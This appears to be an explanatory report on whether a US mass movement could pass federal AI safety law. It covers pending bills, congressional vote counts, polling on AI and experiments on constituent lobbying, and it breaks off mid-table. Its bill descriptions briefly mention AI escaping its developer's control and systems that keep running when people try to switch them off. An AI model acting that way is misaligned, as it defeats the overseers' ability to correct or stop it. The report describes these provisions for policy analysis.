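# Can a mass political movement pass AI safety laws in the United States, and what staff and structure would it need?

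## What a movement would have to achieve in Congress

AI safety legislation means laws that bind the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, in order to prevent large-scale harm or loss of human control. Few companies build these models, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-safety statutes, but as of early December 2026 the federal government has none. The national accord that the heads of the large companies signed with President Donald Trump in September relies largely on voluntary measures such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

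In a September poll that AP cites, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In early December, a new group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects support in Congress to grow as Americans press their representatives. Whether he is right depends partly on the public and partly on how Congress works.

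### What counts as a mass movement

Here a mass movement means large numbers of people who repeatedly act together for a political aim, through organisations that can call on them. Favourable opinion alone does not meet that definition, because the 64% who told pollsters that AI is moving too fast have never acted together and nobody has a list of them.

Suppose a petition for AI safety law collects 60,000 names. Spread evenly over the 435 House districts, that is about 138 people per district. This is a respectable number when a seat can change hands by 317 votes, the margin in southern Minnesota this year according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026). But a signature takes a minute and commits the signer to nothing further, so the organisers need a way to reach the signers again. Without one, the petition is only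 a poll of people who chose to respond. If one signer in twenty later comes to a meeting with the local representative, about seven people in each district will have acted twice, and a movement could grow from them.

A lobby group with ten staff in Washington has the opposite problem: it acts repeatedly but can exist without any members. Its staff may influence the wording of a bill more than all 60,000 signers do. It is an interest group, an organisation that presses officials on behalf of a cause or a clientele. The same ten staff would be running the headquarters of a movement if they had 200,000 members in local chapters who acted when asked.

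Coalitions of organisations are harder to classify, because they are part of a mass movement to the extent that the organisations' members would telephone Congress about AI. On 16 September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to ask for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation of models, and a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Some have large memberships, but most of those members joined for other causes, and a senator cannot tell from an executive's signature how many of them would call about AI.

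### The claim in five premises

The claim that such a movement could give the country an effective AI safety law rests on five premises.

1. Campaigners can make public worry about AI intense and organised. Polls that ask how much AI weighs in a person's vote bear on this, as do the membership and turnout of existing campaigns. Polls that ask only which side people take do not.
2. Legislators respond to organised constituents. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which researchers arrange for some legislators and not others to hear from constituents and then compare what they do.
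3. That response can carry a bill past every veto point, meaning every stage at which one person or body can stop it. Here the evidence is the vote arithmetic, together with the record of earlier campaigns that had mass support and still lost in Congress.
4. The law that results reduces the danger. This depends on the text of the bills and on whether regulators have the people and the tests to apply them.
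5. The movement's influence lasts long enough for Congress to keep the law and for agencies to enforce it. The history of single-issue groups that have held their ground for decades is the obvious place to look.

Each of the five premises depends on the ones before it, so the uncertainty compounds. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). At 60% each, it is below 8%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a campaign can look promising at every step and still be unlikely to succeed.

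The chain also makes the case look somewhat worse than it is. Congress might act without any movement, after a bad enough accident or because the companies want a single national rule. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that OpenAI was lobbying members in September for mandatory national requirements. In either case, organised constituents would matter mainly for what the law contains. A movement that fails in Washington may also win in state capitals. Campaigners and their donors need to estimate how much a movement changes the odds, because one that improves them can be worth funding even if they stay poor.

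### From introduction to signature

The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill on frontier models, is a convenient example. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. A committee's chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and then a markup, the session at which members amend it and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair can block a bill by doing nothing, and most bills die that way. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, which takes 218 signatures, but majority-party members who sign one defy their own leaders.

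After committee, the leadership chooses whether and when the bill reaches the floor. Passage there takes a simple majority.

The Senate repeats the process with its own committees. A bill of this sort would most likely go to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz of Texas chairs until January. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired it from 2021 to 2025, could then return, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted. On the Senate floor, opponents can filibuster, which means prolonging debate to prevent a vote. Ending a filibuster (cloture) takes 60 of 100 votes. Bills on AI-related subjects can reach 60 votes. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan energy permitting bill that includes protection for electricity customers against data-centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The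 New Congress* (2026).

Both chambers must then pass the same text, which gives negotiators a late chance to drop a clause. The president can sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. All this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The current one, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and the sponsors of the proposals described below would have to reintroduce them.

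A shorter route is to attach AI safety measures to a must-pass bill, a bill that Congress passes almost every year. Members use such bills to pass measures that might never get floor time alone. Examples include the annual defence authorisation and the 12 appropriations bills that fund the government. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) lists the appropriations bills among the must-pass legislation of the coming Congress. In November 2026, members of both parties were using this route to limit the sale of AI chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Those restrictions would apply to chip sellers and place no new safety duties on model developers, but the method for passing such duties would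 be the same.

A president can stop a measure attached to the defence bill only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post. Congress overrode him within ten days, by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.

A measure attached to a large bill can still be blocked, however, because a few senior members settle the final text in private and tend to remove anything that could delay the rest. A measure in an appropriations bill also usually expires at the end of the fiscal year. A reporting duty or funding for a government testing office would fit into a large bill more easily than a complete licensing system. Opponents of regulation can use large bills too. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate removed it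 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The votes from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. After the Minnesota recount, they have 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173 (Commander 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The remaining two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December, and Republicans are favourites in both (CNA, *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*). The Senate will have 56 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans. The table assumes that every member votes, every Democrat supports the bill, and Republicans win both Louisiana seats.

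| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 of 175 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 175 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |

Where Democrats don't have enough votes on their own, each one who defects raises the number in the last column by one. A bill that loses six Democratic senators needs ten Republicans to end a filibuster. Cloture takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, so a supporter's absence has the same effect as a no vote, but an override takes two-thirds of those who vote, so absences can lower the number needed.

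Four Republican senators is a modest number to win over. Thune and Cruz took part in talks on a safety bill this autumn. Josh Hawley of Missouri has a bill with a Democrat, Chris Murphy, that would make developers and operators of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) liable for hacking. Finding eleven senators and thirty representatives who would vote against a president of their own party would be much harder.

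Much therefore depends on Trump. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto", then added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point, NPR reported. His record on AI is mixed. In September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), and he told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams. Yet he had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, as Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* noted. He might sign a narrow bill, but his present statements suggest that a ban on superintelligence would need enough votes to override a veto.

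Once Democrats from safe districts support a bill, recruiting more of their constituents does little to help it pass. The movement would still need Republican votes, and some of the Republicans who could provide them will listen to the White House first.

### What the main bills would require

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would place more duties on larger AI developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a safety report with each new model and notify the government of serious incidents. A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly independent audit. A developer with more than $5 billion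 in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private body with access to unredacted records at any time.

The legal definition of catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without human oversight, or escape from its developer's or user's control. If such a risk is imminent, the secretary of commerce may suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a new finding. The penalty is up to $10 million a day for violating an order and up to $1 million for most other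 breaches.

Several details of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bear on the fourth premise. The verifier must judge whether mitigation is good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a considerable chance of disaster. The new under secretary who runs the scheme may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could stay outside the law. The duties would also take effect slowly. If a president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, the government's minimum requirements would be due that December and the first company plans in July 2028.

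The hardest fight over the bill is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The federal rule can be a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more, or a floor, which stops them only from requiring less. The July text leaned towards a ceiling. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but would spare general law, protections for minors and rules for those who use AI. The summary from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the kind of law the clause targets. A movement could therefore win a federal law that overrides stronger state laws, which is why the September coalition asked for a floor.

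Trahan has since moved that way. On 19 November she released a new outline under which more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that somebody would still have to decide which laws are "more protective". The revision also widens incident reporting and adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. But Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, Lau and colleagues report, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A federal floor that states can exceed is better for the states, but the White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the change will probably make the bill harder to sell to the Republicans whose votes it needs.

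The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut down the model, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day for lacking the switch and up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

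A power to shut down a system helps only if someone notices the danger in time, and the bill has no equivalent of the FRONTIER Act's standing verifiers. Its political position is better, since Moran is one of the chairs of a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. The bill had only been introduced by mid-November, when Crowell & Moring listed it among the measures Lieu plans to push in the new Congress.

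*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligence, according to their summary. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Companies that break the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements with the same aims.

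The bill's reach depends largely on how it defines superintelligence. The summary's definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, and a strict regulator could apply those words to models already on sale. Crowell & Moring report more concrete criteria in the bill, such as the capacity to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to switch the system off. Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in both chambers in September, and Sanders was still arguing for it on the Senate floor in the first week of December. But Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has promised legislation that keeps America "at the forefront of innovation", which seems unlikely to include a pause.

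Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who may soon chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, has two AI bills. His earlier Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that he introduced the second, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, shortly before the midterms with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The newer bill had no Republican co-sponsor when it was introduced, so its sponsors have yet to find any of the four Republican votes they need for cloture.

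Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, came closer to such a coalition. In September she was negotiating with Cruz and Thune over a bill that would require developers to work with government experts to test models for catastrophic risks, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft from the Senate negotiators that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. In November Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On 4 December AP still found no consensus on which core ideas could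 reach a final bill, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

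## Public worry about AI and how much it decides votes

Senators deciding whether to reopen the stalled talks will want to know how voters would respond. Most polls can't show this because they measure the direction of opinion. Direction is which side people take, intensity is how strongly they feel, and salience is how much the issue weighs in their vote or in a legislator's attention. Someone who thinks AI is extremely bad for society may still choose a senator based on gas prices.

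Suppose 70% of the voters in a House district want mandatory safety tests for AI, and 2% would choose a candidate on that issue alone. If 300,000 people vote, a representative who opposes the tests disagrees with 210,000 of them, but only 6,000 will vote against her because of it. Perhaps half of those were going to vote against her anyway. If the other 3,000 switch to her opponent, her margin falls by 6,000 votes, or two percentage points. That can decide a close race, but it won't change the result in a district she wins by twenty points.

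### What Americans think of AI

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents did not have to choose between the two or give up anything else for either.

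*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national surveys from 2026, because a single poll can mislead. It leaves out online panels that anyone can join, since their results are sometimes badly wrong. One such panel found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

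All five surveys found more negative views of AI than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the answer choices. In June, Pew gave 3,488 adults the option of saying they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. In October, Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 57% said bad and 42% said good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more people said "extremely bad" (17%) than "extremely good" (2%).

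Support for binding rules is broader still. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, while 9% were against it. This result is more believable than most because the question included a drawback.

Support for a halt varies much more from poll to poll, so Sanders and his opponents can each cite one in their favor. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First's online poll of 2,064 adults for Politico found 48% for a pause and 31% for carrying on, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Common Dreams reported that Data for Progress found more than two-thirds of voters behind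 the Sanders–Casar proposal. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, very few wanted to stop AI completely. A pause until someone has checked for safety is easier to agree to than a permanent end, and "slow down" attracts people who might otherwise pick either.

### What the worry is about

The most common fear about AI is job loss, though people worry more about other people's jobs than their own. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the country over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. But in Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026), only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The 27% may matter more to a campaign than the 71%, since people who fear for their own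 pay are more likely to act.

Nearly two-thirds of the adults Quinnipiac polled by telephone in March thought AI would make education worse, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

When people explain in their own words why they oppose data centres, they mention AI itself less often than one might expect. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Environmental damage was the most common reason at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13%, and utility bills at 10%. The FRONTIER Act would do nothing for someone worried about groundwater, because it regulates AI models and not data centres.

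Quinnipiac found that 73% are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Other pollsters get results close to the 38% when they ask for a firmer judgement. In the Ipsos survey, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, and in Politico's poll, 37% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity or posed a significant risk of doing so. Roughly a third of adults or more therefore seem to take the danger seriously. More people fear other harms from AI. Ipsos found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing.

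People also worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% said they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. A campaign that talks only about loss of control therefore addresses the main concern of the smaller group. A campaign for the FRONTIER Act can talk about both risks, because the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers both.

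### How much AI weighed in the midterms

In the national exit poll, which had a sample of 79,668, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote, a figure campaigners seized on after the election. Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026) gives higher figures for the other four issues: government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the Iran war (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%).

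The five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter called nearly four of the five factors crucial or major. Because voters could rate almost every factor highly, the question cannot show which one decided their vote, nor does it measure whether the AI issue changed anyone's vote. It also combines AI with data centres, so a retired farmer angry about his power bill and a programmer afraid of extinction give the same answer. The 56% does show that more than half of voters thought the subject worth taking seriously in a congressional election, while the other 44% called it a minor factor or none.

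*Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) splits NBC's version of the figure into 23% who said "crucial" and 33% who said "major". The "crucial" share is more informative than the combined figure because it is the stronger answer. The AP Voter Poll also found that about a quarter said "crucial", according to Times Leader's *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*. The AP result probably doesn't independently confirm NBC's, because the polling firm SSRS ran the exit poll for a consortium of media organisations (Asianet Newsable, *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes*, 2026), and several outlets seem to have reported the same interviews under their own names.

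Two surveys of registered voters before the election used stricter wording and got lower numbers for AI: Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*.

| Survey | What counted as a yes | AI | Highest-ranked issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| National exit poll | "Crucial" or "major" factor in the vote | 56% | Corruption, 90% |
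| Pew Research Center | "Very important" to the vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC | New AI laws should be one of Congress's highest priorities | About 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |

In Pew's survey, 44% called AI very important, ranking it eleventh of sixteen issues, just behind gun policy. The share was 54% among those who supported Democratic candidates and 34% among those who supported Republicans. The lower Republican share matters because ending a Senate filibuster will require Republican votes.

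Asking voters to name one issue is a stricter test of how much AI matters to them. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and three in ten said the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. The remaining three in ten were split among healthcare, immigration, the war, AI and everything else.

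Pew's July survey allows a rough guess at AI's share. Pew asked voters which issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and Financial Express' *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that 9% chose government ethics and reform and 7% chose immigration. In the exit poll, the nearest equivalents, corruption and immigration enforcement, scored 90% and 73%, so about a tenth of each figure remains when people must pick one issue. The same ratio would reduce AI's 56% to 5% or 6%. The two surveys differ in timing and wording, so the true share could easily be half that, and many of those voters would have data centres in mind.

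Votes in the 2026 elections support the same conclusion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. The August survey, however, found that opponents of data centres leaned towards Democrats even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. This is only a correlation, and some Democrats may have turned against data centres because their candidates did.

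Advocacy groups often ask whether a position would make people more or less likely to support a politician. Demand Progress found that 61% of Democratic voters would be less likely to back a Democrat who voted to block state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Such questions also mostly measure which position voters favor, because respondents are reacting to a single fact about an imaginary politician. In a real election, the same voters know the candidate's party and view on abortion, and have probably never heard about the AI vote.

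### The data-centre ballot measures

In November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, according to a Ballotpedia and CNBC count cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The measures included bans, temporary moratoriums and non-binding advisory votes. The industry's side won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects.

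Another reported figure, 33 victories, comes from the tracker Data Centers on the Ballot. The news site Stateline cited it late on election night, when 33 measures had passed or were leading and about a dozen were still uncounted, so it is compatible with the later count of 40 wins out of 41. The tracker's total was about 45 measures, so it probably included a few that Ballotpedia and CNBC left out.

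These results are better evidence of organisation than any poll, because somebody in each place had to get the question onto the ballot. They are weaker evidence of how much the issue matters to voters, who were already at the polls and could support the measure without giving up a preferred candidate. The places were also atypical, since measures tend to appear where opposition is already strong. Congress will never put the FRONTIER Act to a referendum, so campaigners cannot repeat the method in Washington.

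### From opinion to policy

Congress might eventually pass safety standards if 86% of the public wants them. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known test of whether public support has this effect. It took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. It then compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes and at the 90th percentile of income, and with the positions of major interest groups.

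Middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well on its own. When Gilens and Page added affluent opinion and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income opinion fell almost to zero, while the other two had large effects. They also found a strong bias against change, which happened only about 43% of the time even when 80% of the public wanted it.

Critics attacked the first result more than the second. *When Do the Rich Win?* (J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) pointed out that middle-income and rich majorities agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the statistical method would underestimate middle-income influence even if that influence were considerable. Peter Enns made a related criticism, and Gilens replied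 that getting what you want because richer people also want it is "democracy by coincidence".

For AI, the dispute over the rich matters less than the 43% figure, which the critics mostly do not dispute. That figure is an average across many kinds of policy, and a bill that faces a filibuster and a hostile president probably does worse. However, Gilens and Page did not design their test around how prominent an issue is, and other work suggests that prominence helps. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared 39 state policies with opinion in each state. Policy matched the majority view only about half the time, but it followed opinion more closely on issues that the public heard more about.

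### The people who care most

Political scientists call the minority who care intensely about one subject an issue public. Philip Converse suggested in 1964 that the electorate consists largely of such groups, each following its own concerns and knowing little about the rest. Jon Krosnick (1990) found that people who call an issue personally important hold more stable views on it and give it more weight when they judge candidates. A legislator has more reason to fear a few thousand people who will still remember her vote at the next election than a broad majority who will have forgotten it.

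Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison (2020) found little evidence that voters give more weight to the issues they say are important. If they are right, even the 23% figure for "crucial" is a poor guide to how many votes AI moved, and campaigners would do better to count what people do, such as coming to two meetings about AI, than to rely on what they say in a survey.

The age of voters is also a disadvantage for the movement. In the Ipsos survey, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, against 53% of those aged 40 and over. But only about one midterm voter in ten was under 30, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

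Even if only a small share of voters cared about AI above everything else, there could be enough of them to organise. Roughly 110 million people voted in the 2022 midterms, and 1% of an electorate that size would be about 1.1 million people, or some 2,500 in the average House district. At most about one in eighteen of the 1.1 million could have signed the imaginary petition with 60,000 names.

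## What pressure from constituents does to legislators

An average House district may hold 2,500 people who care about AI more than any other issue, but its representative will know about them only if they get in touch. In testimony to the House, Neblo (2025) reported that only 22% of adults said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. People tend to exaggerate their civic activity, so the true share is probably about one in seven.

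Pressure from many ordinary constituents, called grassroots advocacy, can change a legislator's vote in three ways. She may learn what her constituents want. She may learn how strongly they want it, because someone who drives an hour to her office probably cares more than someone who answers a pollster. Or she may fear that they will vote against her.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If legislators mainly lack information, a good local poll should move them as much as a hundred phone calls. If they want to know how strongly constituents feel, a visit should move them more than a form email, which takes seconds to send. If they fear for their seats, those in close districts should respond most.

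### Experiments in state legislatures

Records of ordinary campaigns can't show whether contact changes votes, because advocates often contact legislators who already lean toward their position. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators are contacted.

In 2009, Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University published an experiment he had run in New Hampshire with public-health groups that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of state legislators and did not email the rest. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of the evidence on message campaigns, the targeted legislators received about three emails each and were 20 percentage points more likely to support the bill. That effect seems far too large for three emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably gets little mail.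 Bergan suggested in his conclusion, reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), that phone calls might have a larger effect.

Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, tested whether phone calls from constituents affected Michigan legislators' votes on a 2011 bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. A consulting firm called voters, described the bill, asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it, and put those who agreed through to the legislator's office. Legislators in the treatment groups were due to get 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks, and the control group got none. On the final vote, the targeted legislators were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

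The number of calls made no detectable difference, and legislators in close districts reacted no more than those in safe ones. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. This fits the idea that calls work by informing legislators. If they worked by threatening lost votes, 65 calls should have had more effect than 22, and legislators in close districts should have reacted more.

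But Michigan has only 148 legislators, and the experiment divided them among four groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Of the ten traits that Bergan and Cole checked, only party seemed to change the effect, and even that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. So campaigners can't learn from this study whether Republicans, whose votes an AI bill needs in the Senate, respond more or less than Democrats.

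A third experiment gave legislators information about local opinion without pressuring them. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion.

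A movement should plan to reach each legislator it needs, rather than contact some and rely on them to pass such information on to colleagues, because the evidence that they do so is weak. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the New Mexico data in 2014 and concluded that this spillover nearly doubled the total effect. He later found a coding error and withdrew the conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2016) because the corrected evidence was too weak to support it.

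A movement also can't rely on sending legislators polls. Kalla and Porter (2021), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered 2,346 legislators information about opinion in their districts. Few looked at it, and it did little to correct the views of those who did. The New Mexico legislators may have paid attention because they were about to vote on the exact proposals in the survey.

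### What congressional staff know about constituents

Members of Congress learn about most constituents through their staff. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior congressional aides in 2017. Offices log calls, emails and letters in a database, label them by topic and position, and often screen out messages from people who aren't constituents. Before a vote or a speech, staff look up how many constituents contacted the office and which side they took. They seldom use polls on policy, partly because polling one district is expensive.

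Three of the same researchers had surveyed 101 senior aides in 2016 and published the results in 2019. They asked the aides to guess what share of people in their district or state supported each of five policies, then compared the guesses with estimates from large national surveys. The guesses were poor on all five. For example, 91% of the aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide.

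Fear of losing did not seem to make aides better informed. Those who expected their boss to win by only two points still misjudged constituents' support for background checks by about 43 points. Aides tended to assume that constituents shared their own views. Those who relied more on mass-membership groups than on business groups guessed more accurately. But this is only a correlation, and the membership groups in the study were liberal ones whose positions the public happened to share.

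State politicians make similar mistakes. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) used surveys of 3,765 politicians and found that in 2012 and 2014, politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

An aide to a Republican senator may therefore not know that 86% of adults want AI companies to meet independent safety standards. If so, constituents could make a difference just by saying what they think. But if the aide already knows and the senator opposes the standards anyway, repeating the information won't help. The senator would need a reason to expect consequences for opposing them.

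### Which contacts staff heed

In late 2010, the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, asked their staff how much various kinds of contact would influence an undecided member. Its report, *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011), found that 46% said in-person visits from constituents would have a lot of influence. The figure was about 20% for individually written letters and emails, 14% for phone calls, 8% for a lobbyist's visit and 1% for form emails. Another 50% said form emails would have some influence.

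Aides have an obvious reason to tell a surveyor that they listen to voters more than to lobbyists, and the foundation has a reason to publish that result because it trains citizens to lobby. The survey's ranking of different kinds of constituent contact is more believable than its comparison of voters with lobbyists, because no aide looks bad for preferring a letter to a phone call.

Henderson and colleagues tested part of the ranking with an experiment inside the 2016 survey. They asked aides to imagine receiving letters about a bill, and randomly varied the number of letters, how similar the wording was, and who had sent them. Aides then rated, from one to four, how likely they would be to tell the member about the letters, how much the letters would count in their advice, and how representative of constituents the letters seemed.

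| Letters in the scenario | Likely to mention | Weight in advice | Seems representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.08 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
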